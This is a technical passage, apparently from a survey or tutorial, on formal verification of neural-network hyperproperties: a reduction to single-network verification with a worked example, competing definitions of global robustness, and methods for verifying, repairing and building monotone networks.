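The proof holds for any deterministic N, regardless of how it works or how large it is, as long as the auxiliary networks are exact. A verifier that is sound for M is therefore sound for the hyperproperty, and one that is complete for M always decides whether the hyperproperty holds, given enough time. If the verifier finds a point w with M(w) < 0, the engineer can run the generator on w to get the actual inputs, then run the original network on each to confirm the violation.

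In the composed network, the generated inputs go both to the copies of N and directly to the satisfaction function, which may depend on them. The verifier must therefore support general computational graphs, not just chains of layers. Boetius and Leue suggest α,β-CROWN, which already supported such graphs in 2023.

### The worked example

For the example network with δ = 0.1, the box is [−1, 1] × [−0.1, 0.1]. The composed network takes a point (x, t) from this box and computes the following:

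- x′ = clip(x + t) = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(x + t + 1))
- y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- y′ = ReLU(x′) + ReLU(−x′)
- M(x, t) = ε − ReLU(y − y′) − ReLU(y′ − y)

The last line is ε − |y − y′|. Some values of M are easy to work out by hand:

| x | t | x′ | y | y′ | M(x, t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | ε − 0.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.26 | ε − 0.04 |
| −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | ε |
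| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ε |

In the third row, the two inputs have opposite signs and the same absolute value. In the fourth, clipping has moved the second input back to 1.

The smallest possible value of M is ε − 0.1. The absolute values of two numbers never differ by more than the numbers themselves do, so |y − y′| ≤ |x − x′| ≤ 0.1 everywhere in the box, and the first row reaches this limit. The example network therefore meets the requirement exactly when ε ≥ 0.1. For ε = 0.15, M is never below 0.05. For ε = 0.05, the point (0.5, 0.1) gives M = −0.05, and the generator maps it to the counterexample x = 0.5, x′ = 0.6.

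At ε = 0.1, the requirement holds but the minimum of M is exactly 0. This can matter in practice because the theorem only requires M to be non-negative, while α,β-CROWN is meant to prove that a function is strictly positive on a box, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). The engineer can avoid this problem by proving the requirement for a slightly larger ε, such as 0.1001.

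The theorem guarantees the same answer for the composed network, but finding that answer can still be hard. The original network has two ReLUs and the composed network has eight: two for clipping, four for the two copies and two for the final absolute value. The maximum number of sign combinations rises from 4 to 256, although many of these can't occur.

Interval bounds also become much looser. They give a range of [0, 2] for both y and y′, so y − y′ lies in [−2, 2] and the output of each of the last two ReLUs lies in [0, 2]. The lower bound on M is then ε − 4, while the true minimum is ε − 0.1. With interval bounds and no splitting, we can therefore prove the requirement only for ε ≥ 4, even though two outputs of this network never differ by more than 1.

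Different ways of writing the same auxiliary network can give different bounds. Suppose the engineer writes the last absolute value as max(y − y′, y′ − y), and the verifier handles the maximum as one operation instead of breaking it into ReLUs. Both arguments lie in [−2, 2], so the maximum is at most 2 and the lower bound improves to ε − 2. The formula −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) also computes the clipping exactly, but for z = x + t, interval arithmetic bounds its result by [−1.1, 1.1], whereas the nested version gives [−1, 1].

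### Requirements the formalism cannot express

The formalism covers only statements that begin with "for all" and compare a fixed number of runs. This excludes the requirement that every applicant whom a lender rejects could get approval by changing something within their control, which has the form "for every input there exists another". No fixed number of runs can refute this requirement, because an untried change might succeed, so it has no satisfaction function of the kind the theorem needs.

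Sometimes the engineer can prove a stronger statement that the formalism does cover. If the lender can name a specific change, such as repaying a certain amount of debt, the generator can return each applicant together with the same applicant after repayment. The satisfaction function then checks that the network approves at least one of the two. Proving this establishes the original requirement, but a counterexample shows only that this particular change doesn't always work.

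Because a specification can compare only a fixed number of runs, it also cannot limit the average output over the whole domain. Each run needs its own copy of the network, so a fairness requirement that compares ten values of a sensitive attribute at once needs ten copies.

The box must be bounded too. Image pixels already have a smallest and a largest value, but the developer of a house-price model has to choose a maximum floor area, and the proof doesn't apply to larger houses.

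The formalism also cannot express requirements on probabilities. A lender may have to show that the approval rate for a disadvantaged group is at least 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. No single pair of applicants can violate this requirement, because it depends on how common each kind of applicant is. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) extends satisfaction functions to such requirements, using one set of functions to define events and another function to compare their probabilities.

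The 80% requirement involves four probabilities:

- p₁, that an applicant is disadvantaged and gets approval
- p₂, that an applicant is disadvantaged
- p₃, that an applicant is advantaged and gets approval
- p₄, that an applicant is advantaged

Each event has a satisfaction function that looks at one run, with a minimum for "and" as before. The final condition is

(p₁ × p₄) / (p₂ × p₃) − 0.8 ≥ 0.

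Suppose 30% of applicants are disadvantaged, and the network approves half of them and 60% of the others. Then p₁ = 0.15, p₂ = 0.3, p₃ = 0.42 and p₄ = 0.7. The ratio is about 0.83, so the network passes.

The algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on each probability and tightens them by splitting the input space until they show whether the condition holds. In a case study with aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. The bounds are certain, unlike statistical estimates from a sample of inputs, but they hold only for the input distribution the user supplies. Even for a single probability and uniformly distributed inputs, the problem is theoretically as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

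### Practical evidence

Boetius and Leue report no experiments and leave the evaluation to future work. They also say their formalism doesn't remove the need for specialised techniques. They see it as useful for comparing general verifiers with specialised ones and for checking specifications for which no specialised verifier exists.

Boetius and Leue had some reason to expect that general verifiers could handle global specifications. A 2017 study had found that the tools of its time could not verify global robustness, but later methods verified global robustness and fairness. Boetius and Leue suggest that networks may in practice use only a small fraction of the possible sign combinations, which would leave far fewer cases for branch and bound to check.

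*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for general verifiers on a related test. The test had two sets of 50 problems about collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 neurons each. The problems used a new file format that allows several networks, or several runs of one network, in the same query.

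The first set tested monotonicity, and four tools found a counterexample to every problem. General tools can therefore find pairs of inputs that violate a requirement, but this set couldn't test whether they can prove one, since none of the requirements held. The second set, judging by its name, related networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems, proving 46 and finding counterexamples to the other 4. So a general verifier can prove statements that involve more than one run, at least for networks this small.

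These results don't test Boetius and Leue's encoding directly, because each tool could translate the problems in its own way. PyRAT proved 40 problems in the second set, and its developers credit a technique that tracks relations between inputs and networks. Agate, another entrant, works more like the reduction theorem, merging the network and the specification into a single model. It didn't take part in these two benchmarks, and its overall score was 0, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

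The paper *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026), which sets out the theory behind the new format, argues against merging networks before verification, partly because the solver can then no longer share bounds between copies of the same network. In the worked example, if both copies were declared to be the same function on the same domain, a verifier could establish once that the output lies in [0, 1] and use this bound for both. The merged network contains eight ReLUs, with no record of which ones correspond.

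Their other objection is that the developer does not deploy the merged file. The theorem guarantees that a proof about M carries over to N only if the software that built M copied N correctly and the auxiliary networks are exact. If someone typed [−0.05, 0.05] instead of [−0.1, 0.1] for the shift t, a sound verifier would appear to prove the example requirement for ε = 0.05, even though the requirement is false. The verifier can't catch this mistake, because the statement it proved about the composed network is true.

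## Definitions of global robustness

Before a verifier can check global robustness, someone has to decide exactly what the term means, and the obvious definition doesn't work. Local robustness compares every nearby input with one fixed input x₀. The obvious global version lets both inputs range over the whole domain:

for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, class(N(x)) = class(N(x′)).

Only a classifier that gives every input the same class can meet this requirement on a box-shaped domain. The straight line between any two inputs a and b stays inside the box, and we can divide it into segments no longer than δ. The two ends of each segment must have the same class, so a and b must also have the same class.

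In the example network with δ = 0.1, ten steps lead from 0 to 1. The input 0 is "near zero" and the input 1 is "far from zero", so the class has to change along the way, which it does between 0.4 and 0.5. Ten steps of 0.1 per pixel also turn any image into any other, such as a 3 into a photograph of a cat. With a smaller δ, the same change only takes more steps. If δ is 1/255, the smallest possible change in an 8-bit image, it takes 255 steps.

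The domain doesn't have to be a box, as long as it is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. In a connected domain, we can reach every input from a in steps of at most δ. Anything within δ of a reachable input is reachable too, so any unreachable inputs would lie more than δ away from all the reachable ones, and the domain would consist of two separate pieces.

Some domains consist of separate pieces because features such as marital status take only a few distinct values. Athavale and colleagues describe earlier methods that divide the domain by these values and compare only inputs in the same piece. A classifier can then treat the pieces differently, but the argument above still applies inside each one, so continuous features such as income could never change the decision by themselves.

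Researchers have proposed several weaker definitions but haven't settled on one. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists a number of them and calls for further work on a precise definition. The four below are the most relevant to verification.

### Bounded output change

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, compare output scores instead of classes:

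for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, |N(x)ⱼ − N(x′)ⱼ| ≤ ε for every output j.

(Their version ends with a strict inequality.) Inputs on either side of a decision boundary can now have different classes as long as their scores are similar. The definition also needs only one δ for the whole domain. Local robustness would need a different δ for each point, because an input deep inside a class should tolerate larger changes than an input near its edge.

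The weakness is that the class can still change. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a classifier gives an input the scores 2.0 for "dog" and 1.7 for "cat". A nearby input may have the scores 1.8 and 1.9, so its class changes to "cat". Similarly, the example network with δ = 0.1 meets the requirement for ε = 0.1, yet it classifies 0.45 as "near zero" and 0.55 as "far from zero".

The predicted class cannot change when the highest score leads by more than 2ε, because that score can fall by at most ε and each other score can rise by at most ε. With ε = 0.2, the lead must exceed 0.4 to guarantee this. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that people want a classifier's predicted class to stay the same, and that bounding the output change does not capture this.

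ε is also hard to interpret for a classifier. Dividing all the output scores by 100 makes every change 100 times smaller without changing any predicted class, so a small ε means little unless we know how far the top score leads the others. This is less of a problem when the outputs have units. A house-price model has no classes, and a bound of 5,000 euros is easy to understand. Fukuda and colleagues still used this definition in 2026, for one output at a time, and gave the example of an adaptive cruise control whose actions should not change drastically between similar situations.

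Katz and colleagues considered the global property too hard to verify in 2017, so for the time being they suggested fixing one of the two inputs again but keeping the bound ε on the scores. They tested this weaker property on a collision-avoidance network at five arbitrary points with δ = 0.018. It failed at two points for ε = 0.01, at one for ε = 0.02 and at none for ε = 0.03.

### A rejection class

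The second approach keeps the comparison of classes but lets the network decline to answer. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, a refusal counts as an extra class, written ⊥. The requirement becomes:

for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, either class is ⊥ or both classes are the same.

This avoids the impossibility argument because a walk from a dog to a cat can now pass through rejected inputs. It must do so, because if every point on the walk had an ordinary class, consecutive points would again share a class, and so would the first and last. The rejected inputs therefore form a buffer between the classes that is too wide to cross in one step of length δ.

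A local robustness check at radius δ/2 is enough to build such a classifier. Suppose the system accepts an input only if all inputs within δ/2 of it have the same class. If it accepts two inputs within δ of each other, their midpoint is within δ/2 of both. The midpoint therefore has the same class as each of them, so the two inputs have the same class.

For the example network with δ = 0.1, this rule rejects the inputs with 0.45 ≤ |x| < 0.55, which make up 10% of the domain. Every accepted "near zero" input is then more than 0.1 away from every accepted "far from zero" input.

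A network can also meet the definition by rejecting everything. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* acknowledges this and therefore also measures how many test inputs the network accepts and classifies correctly. Ideally, the network would reject only inputs that nobody submits, such as static, but whether it does depends on the network and the data. If real inputs from two classes lie within δ of each other, the network has to reject or misclassify some of them.

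Confusing two particular classes sometimes does little harm. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, let the developer choose which classes need a buffer between them, and report lower rejection rates as a result. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen offer a similar option, in which a small change to the input may switch the classification from dog to cat but not from dog to truck.

The definition has two further limits:

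- It doesn't apply to an ordinary classifier without the ⊥ class, as *Beyond Robustness* (2021) points out. The developer has to add the class first, either by training the network with it or by wrapping the network in a run-time check.
- It allows a tiny change to turn an accepted input into a rejected one. An attacker can't get a wrong answer in this way, but may be able to prevent the system from answering. This matters in a car that has to recognise a stop sign.

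### High confidence in one input

The remaining two definitions use the network's own confidence to decide which inputs count. A classifier usually turns its raw scores z₁, …, zₘ, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)).

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Athavale and colleagues proposed the following requirement in 2024:

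for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, if conf(N(x)) > τ, then class(N(x)) = class(N(x′)).

If the network's confidence on an input is above the threshold, no small change to that input may alter the predicted class, whatever the confidence is afterwards. The definition is asymmetric because only one of the two inputs has to be above the threshold. Pairs in which both inputs have low confidence are exempt, so the class can still change at decision boundaries where confidence is low. In the paper's full version, each feature has its own permitted distance, and two different values of a categorical feature are always at distance 1.

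The idea came from computer security. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) consider features that an attacker can change with almost no effort, such as the name of a function in a malicious web page. If the classifier rates a page as malicious with a probability of at least, say, 0.98, no change to these features may make it rate the page as benign. The requirement applies in one direction only, so a change may make a benign page look suspicious.

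Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the winning score's lead over the other scores instead of the softmax probability, and look for the smallest lead that makes the class safe. If the confidence is above τ, every other class has a probability below 1 − τ, so the winning score leads by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for τ = 0.9. The converse holds only for two classes. With ten classes, a lead of 2.2 over each of the nine others may correspond to a confidence of only 0.5.

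This relation also connects the asymmetric definition with bounded output change. If a network's logits change by at most ε, a class that leads by more than 2ε remains the predicted class, so the network satisfies the asymmetric definition for every τ with ln(τ/(1 − τ)) ≥ 2ε. A threshold of 0.6 is enough for ε = 0.2, and one of about 0.88 is enough for ε = 1. The converse doesn't hold, because a network's logits may vary widely among inputs that all belong to the same class.

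### High confidence in both inputs

Suppose a network classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it a cat with 60% confidence. With τ = 0.8, this violates the asymmetric definition. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that this is too strict if people don't rely on answers with low confidence, for instance because a person reviews them. Their symmetric definition therefore requires high confidence in both inputs:

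for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, if conf(N(x)) > τ and conf(N(x′)) > τ, then class(N(x)) = class(N(x′)).

The dog and the cat no longer count as a violation. If the changed image were a cat with 85% confidence, they would.

The asymmetric definition implies the symmetric one. If two inputs are within δ of each other and both have confidence above τ, the first input's confidence is enough for the asymmetric definition to require the same class. The asymmetric definition at τ also implies the symmetric one at any higher threshold, since an input with confidence above the higher threshold also has confidence above τ.

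On a box-shaped domain, the asymmetric definition at distance δ implies the symmetric one at distance 2δ. If two confident inputs are within 2δ of each other, their midpoint is within δ of both, so all three have the same class.

The converse fails, and Athavale and colleagues give a counterexample. A classifier takes one number x, returns the logits x and 0, and chooses class A when x ≥ 0 and class B otherwise. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when |x| > ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Let τ = 0.75 and δ = 1.5.

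- **The symmetric definition holds.** Confident inputs of class A lie above 1.10 and those of class B below −1.10, so they are always more than 2.19 apart.
- **The asymmetric definition fails.** The input 1.1 belongs to class A with a confidence just above 0.75. The input −0.4 is 1.5 away and belongs to class B, with a confidence of about 0.6.

This classifier satisfies the asymmetric definition up to a distance of ln 3 and the symmetric one up to twice that distance, as expected from the halfway argument.

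The choice between the two definitions depends on how the deployed system treats low-confidence answers. If the system rejects every input with confidence τ or less, the symmetric definition is the same as the rejection-class definition for that system. If the system acts on every answer, the symmetric definition offers too little protection, because an attacker can still change a confident "dog" into a low-confidence "cat".

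Both definitions also hold trivially when τ is so high that no input reaches it. A verifier then reports a proof that gives no information about the network's behaviour. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) contains such cases. The experiments searched for the lowest threshold at which small classifiers were robust, including classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When up to four or five binary digits in each numerical feature could change, no valid input reached the returned threshold.

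Athavale and colleagues mention the same risk for their own results. Their quick check found inputs with high enough confidence for three of their four benchmarks, but not for the collision-avoidance network. The check looks at only a few inputs, so that network may still have some.

### Confidence near decision boundaries

The 2024 paper assumes that a network's confidence is relatively low at a decision boundary. This is true on the boundary itself, where two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can have more than 0.5. But the asymmetric definition requires the confidence to stay at or below τ everywhere within δ of another class, and a network's confidence may rise above τ at a much shorter distance than δ.

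We can see this by changing the logits in the counterexample from x and 0 to kx and 0, for a positive k. The class of every input stays the same, but the confidence exceeds 0.75 whenever |x| > 1.10/k. With k = 100, the asymmetric definition fails for any δ larger than about 0.011, and the symmetric one for any δ larger than about 0.022.

The same is true of any classifier. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves every predicted class unchanged, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) proves that a constant above 1 raises the confidence. The reason is visible if we write the confidence as

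1 / (1 + sum of exp(zⱼ − z_top) over all other classes j),

where z_top is the largest logit. Each difference zⱼ − z_top is negative. A larger constant makes it more negative, so the sum shrinks and the confidence approaches 1.

An engineer can therefore change whether a classifier satisfies the definitions without changing the class of any input. By the walking argument, every classifier with more than one class has two inputs within δ of each other that it classifies differently. Unless one of them is an exact tie, a large enough constant raises the confidence of both above τ and violates both definitions. A small enough constant brings the confidence of every input close to 1/m, where m is the number of classes. If τ is greater than 1/m, no input then has confidence above τ, and both definitions hold vacuously.

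With two classes, the engineer can compensate by moving the threshold. Doubling the logits turns a confidence of 0.75 into 0.9, so checking the rescaled network at τ = 0.9 is the same as checking the original at 0.75. With more classes this doesn't always work, because rescaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example with three classes, in which confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 become 0.411 and 0.428 after dividing the logits by 3. It also argues that such reversals affect very few inputs.

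Image classifiers tend to have very high confidence. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a mean of 0.981 for another image classifier. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore exclude few ordinary images. *ADS-C* also reports that 2.4% to 13.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset, were close to a change of class, meaning that the winning class was less than e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up.

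High confidence on ordinary images is a problem only if the images are near a decision boundary, and they often are. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the distance from test images to the boundary in many perpendicular directions. In a large number of these directions, the boundary was only slightly farther away than at its closest point, and this was similar across network architectures. The two confidence studies used different networks, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that many images have both a confidence close to 1 and a boundary nearby.

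*RAT* (2025) compared the two quantities more directly, using an input's robust radius, the distance over which its class stays the same, to detect misclassified images. Among predictions with high softmax confidence, the radius still separated correct from incorrect predictions better than other confidence scores did, so softmax confidence is an imperfect substitute for distance from the boundary.

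Overconfidence doesn't invalidate a proof of the asymmetric definition, because the verifier must prove, rather than assume, that confidence is at most τ within δ of other classes. An overconfident network fails this check. However, many ordinary networks may fail at any threshold that still leaves a useful share of inputs above it. A claim of global robustness at τ = 0.99 is hard to judge without knowing how many real inputs have confidence above 0.99.

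The rejection rule in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* avoids the scaling problem. It compares the top logit's lead over the others with a bound on how fast the logits can change, and multiplying the logits by a positive constant multiplies both by that constant.

### What each definition permits and forbids

None of the definitions requires correct answers. A classifier that gives every image the same scores, with "cat" the highest, satisfies all of them. In the table, "nearby" means within δ.

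| Definition | Permits | Forbids | Other easy ways to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class for all nearby inputs | Only constant classifiers, on a connected domain | Any decision boundary | None |
| Bounded output change | Different classes for nearby inputs, if each score changes by at most ε | A change of more than ε in any score, even if the class stays the same | Shrink all the scores |
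| Rejection class | A nearby input that the network rejects | Two nearby accepted inputs with different classes | Reject every input |
| Confidence-based, asymmetric | Different classes for nearby inputs, if both have confidence of at most τ | A different class near any input with confidence above τ | Choose τ above every confidence the network reaches |
| Confidence-based, symmetric | Different classes for nearby inputs, if at least one has confidence of at most τ | Different classes for nearby inputs that both have confidence above τ | Choose τ above every confidence the network reaches |

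## Monotonicity

Unlike global robustness, monotonicity has an agreed definition. A network is non-decreasing in input i if raising that input never lowers the output, as long as all the other inputs stay the same:

for all x, x′ with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xₖ = x′ₖ for every k ≠ i, N(x) ≤ N(x′).

For a non-increasing network, the last inequality points the other way.

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of lending, where a higher salary should bring at least as large a loan, all else equal. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) applies the requirement to COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida, where the predicted risk of reoffending should not fall as prior convictions increase, and to chest X-rays, where the predicted probability of disease should not fall with age. People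 can exploit violations. For example, if a pricing model isn't monotone in quality, a seller might get a higher price by reporting lower quality.

A monotonicity requirement can seem plausible but be wrong when all other features are held fixed. Houses with more rooms usually cost more, but more rooms on the same floor area mean smaller rooms, and buyers may pay less for them. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that people can impose monotonicity on features that shouldn't have it. A verifier can't detect a wrong assumption about house prices, because it only checks whether the network satisfies the requirement.

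### Several inputs at once

A network is jointly monotone in several inputs if raising any of them, alone or together, never lowers the output. On a box, this is the same as being monotone in each of them separately, because we can get from x to a larger x′ by raising one input at a time. Every intermediate point lies in the box, and no step lowers the output. A verifier can therefore check the inputs one by one.

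This shortcut only works if the verifier covers the whole domain. Liu and colleagues found a person in the COMPAS data for whom a trained network looked monotone in each of four features when each feature varied alone, but lowering the features together raised the predicted risk. The function ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) on the unit square behaves the same way. It returns 0 at (1, 1) and still returns 0 if we lower either input alone, but it returns 1 at (0, 0). A check of the whole square would find the violation between (0, 0) and (1, 0), where only one input changes.

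### The published encoding and its repair

Boetius and Leue encode monotonicity with an input generator that sorts two numbers. They treat the non-increasing case, while the version here is non-decreasing. Their box contains two complete inputs, a and b. The generator turns these into x and x′ by replacing aᵢ with min(aᵢ, bᵢ) and bᵢ with max(aᵢ, bᵢ), leaving every other coordinate unchanged. The satisfaction function is N(x′) − N(x).

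The generator returns exactly the input set that the paper defines, so the reduction theorem applies. The problem is that this set requires xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ but lets the other coordinates differ. If two inputs a and b have aᵢ = bᵢ, the set contains both (a, b) and (b, a), so the specification requires both N(a) ≤ N(b) and N(b) ≤ N(a). The two outputs must therefore be equal, so the output can depend only on coordinate i.

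Suppose a model prices a house at 3,000 euros per square metre minus 1,000 euros per year of age. Among houses of the same age, the price rises with floor area. But the published encoding also compares houses of different ages, such as a new house of 100 m², priced at 300,000 euros, and a fifty-year-old house of 101 m², priced at 253,000 euros. The larger house is cheaper, so a verifier would report a violation.

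The repaired generator makes both inputs share the other coordinates. Its box has n + 1 numbers: u and v for input i, and a list z for the remaining n − 1 inputs. It returns

G(u, v, z) = ((min(u, v), z), (max(u, v), z)).

Every pair the generator returns agrees outside coordinate i and is correctly ordered in coordinate i. Conversely, every such pair (x, x′) comes from a point in the box, with u = xᵢ, v = x′ᵢ and z equal to the shared coordinates. Using the generator also makes the search smaller, since a model with ten inputs needs a box with 11 dimensions instead of 20. For joint monotonicity, the generator sorts the two values of each chosen coordinate in the same way.

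A verifier that checked the published specification as written would have rejected almost every useful network. Someone who read only the verdict would wrongly conclude that the house-price model isn't monotone in floor area, but the counterexample would reveal the mistake because the houses in it have different ages. Trying the specification on a simple formula known to be monotone, like the one above, would also expose the mistake. A generator that leaves out pairs can lead to a bad network being certified, but this mistake can't, because any network that meets the published requirement also meets the intended one.

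Informal descriptions can leave the same gap. One benchmark in the 2026 competition includes networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return. Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark's monotonicity requirement as "the network should produce a larger output for the larger input", which leaves unclear whether the other coordinates have to match.

The example network has only one input, so both encodings give the same result. With u = −0.2 and v = −0.6, the generator returns the pair (−0.6, −0.2). The network's outputs are 0.6 and 0.2, so the satisfaction function returns −0.4 and the pair is a counterexample. A pair with x < x′ violates monotonicity exactly when x + x′ < 0, which is true of half of all such pairs. The network is monotone on [0, 1], but the satisfaction function is still 0 wherever u = v, so a verifier that only splits the box into smaller boxes may never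 finish.

### The sign of the derivative

A verifier can check monotonicity without comparing two runs, because a ReLU network on a box is non-decreasing in xᵢ if and only if its derivative with respect to xᵢ is at least 0 wherever that derivative exists.

To prove this, we fix all the other inputs and vary xᵢ over its interval. The network's output is then continuous and made of finitely many straight pieces, so it has a slope everywhere except at the kinks between pieces.

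If the network is non-decreasing in xᵢ, the ratio of the change in output to the change in xᵢ is never negative, so its limit, the slope, is never negative either.

Now suppose that no slope is negative, and take two points x and x′ on the line with xᵢ < x′ᵢ. The kinks divide the stretch between them into pieces with slopes s₁, …, sₘ and lengths d₁, …, dₘ. Because the network has no jumps, the changes add up:

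N(x′) − N(x) = s₁d₁ + … + sₘdₘ ≥ 0.

The box matters because it contains the whole line segment between x and x′. If the domain had a gap, the output could drop across the gap even if the slope were never negative within the domain.

Monotonicity becomes an ordinary property when stated for the derivative network, which takes one input x and returns the slope at x. A single run with a negative output refutes monotonicity. Pairing that x with a slightly larger input gives a counterexample for the original network.

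For a network with one hidden layer, N(x) = Σₖ aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ), the slope with respect to xᵢ is Σₖ aₖwₖᵢzₖ, where zₖ is 1 if neuron k is active and 0 otherwise. In the example network, the slope is z₁ − z₂, which is −1 for every negative x.

### Certified monotonic networks

Liu and colleagues minimise this slope over the whole domain with a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables are the input x and the switches zₖ. If lₖ and uₖ are a lower and an upper bound on the value that enters neuron k, the constraint

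lₖ(1 − zₖ) ≤ wₖ·x + bₖ ≤ uₖzₖ

ties each switch to its neuron. A positive value rules out zₖ = 0, and a negative value rules out zₖ = 1. If the minimum slope is at least 0, the network is monotone. The solver doesn't even have to find the exact minimum, because a lower bound of 0 or more is enough.

When the value is exactly 0, the constraint allows both settings of the switch, which can cause a false alarm. For example, the function x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is 0 everywhere and therefore monotone, but at x = 0 the solver may treat both ReLUs as active and compute a slope of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The method is still sound because the solver always considers the true setting of the switches. An engineer can detect the false alarm by running the network at one input on each side of the reported point.

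With 100 hidden neurons, verification took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer, but Liu and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical for around 1,000 switches. Deeper networks are harder to verify because their slope contains products of switches from different layers. Liu and colleagues therefore split a deep network into two-layer blocks and verify each block separately. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network. An increasing network can still fail this check, because two decreasing blocks in a row make an increasing network.

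A normally trained network would usually fail these checks, so Liu and colleagues add a penalty for negative slopes, measured at 1,024 random points in the domain at each training step. They then run the verifier, and if it can't certify the network, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. The penalty also had to apply to slopes barely above 0, because otherwise the minimum slope always ended up just below 0.

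The resulting networks are monotone, but not for trivial reasons. In one of them, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotone input to the output had a negative product of weights. The positive paths always outweigh the negative ones, but a verifier can establish this only by considering which neurons are active together.

### Repair with counterexamples

Sivaraman and colleagues start from a trained network that isn't monotone and correct its outputs one at a time. For an input x, a solver searches all inputs that are no larger than x in the monotone features and equal to it in the others, and the system returns the network's highest output among them. The corrected function, called the upper envelope, is monotone because raising a monotone feature of x only adds candidates to the search, so the maximum can't fall. The lower envelope instead takes the lowest output among all inputs that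 are at least as large as x in the monotone features and equal to it in the others.

The two envelopes can differ greatly. For the example network, the upper envelope is 1 everywhere, because x = −1 is always a candidate and the network outputs 1 there. The lower envelope is ReLU(x). Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope fits the training data better.

With several monotone features, the solver has to search them jointly. For ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), lowering only one input and holding the other fixed would give an envelope of 1 at (1, 0) but 0 at (1, 1), which isn't monotone. A joint search from (1, 1) can reach (0, 0), so the envelope is 1 at both points.

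Because x is fixed, the search is much easier than one for an arbitrary pair. On a car fuel-consumption dataset, this search added only a few seconds to a prediction, whereas finding the worst pair for a single feature took 48 minutes. But the deployed system must run a solver for every prediction, and the delay grows with the size of the network.

The second part of the method improves the network itself. For each training example, the solver finds the worst counterexamples above and below it. In regression tasks, the method relabels the training example and its counterexamples with the average of the network's predictions for them. In classification tasks, it gives the counterexamples the training example's label. Training then continues on the enlarged dataset. This reduced the number of test inputs with counterexamples by 62% on average but did not eliminate them, so the envelope is still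 necessary for a guarantee.

### Networks that are monotone by construction

A developer can also choose an architecture that cannot violate monotonicity. The simplest one has only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions, so each layer is non-decreasing, and so is the whole network. If only some inputs should be monotone, the restriction on the first layer can vary by input. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method by Runje and Shankaranarayana in which each input has an indicator of 1 (increasing), −1 (decreasing) or 0 (free), and all later layers have non-negative weights.

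A ReLU network with non-negative weights can only represent convex functions, whose slope never falls as the input rises. It can't represent a house price that rises steeply with floor area and then levels off. Developers have therefore used activations such as the sigmoid, which flattens out at both ends. These make training harder and keep the output between fixed limits, so the network can't continue a trend beyond its training data.

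Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that ReLU networks with at least four layers can approximate any monotone function if their weights are non-positive instead of non-negative. The function min(x, 0.5), which levels off at 0.5, shows why the sign helps. It equals 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x), which has two negative weights in a row. Each weight reverses the direction, so the result is increasing, but it is not convex. Sartor and colleagues also propose a version that leaves the weights unconstrained and adapts the activation to the sign of each weight. They report that it compares favourably with earlier monotone architectures.

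Min-max networks compute several groups of linear functions with non-negative weights on the monotone inputs, take the minimum within each group, and then take the maximum of those minimums. They can approximate any monotone function too, but have been hard to train. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) credits a smooth version from 2024 with fixing this. It also reports that a credit bureau holds a patent on measuring credit risk with weight-constrained recurrent networks, which process sequences.

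A lattice model stores learned outputs on a grid of inputs and interpolates between them. It is monotone in an input if the stored outputs never decrease as that input increases, which is simple to enforce. However, even with two grid points per input, a lattice over n inputs has 2ⁿ entries, or 8,192 for the 13 features of COMPAS. Deep lattice networks therefore combine many small lattices, each of which takes only a few inputs.

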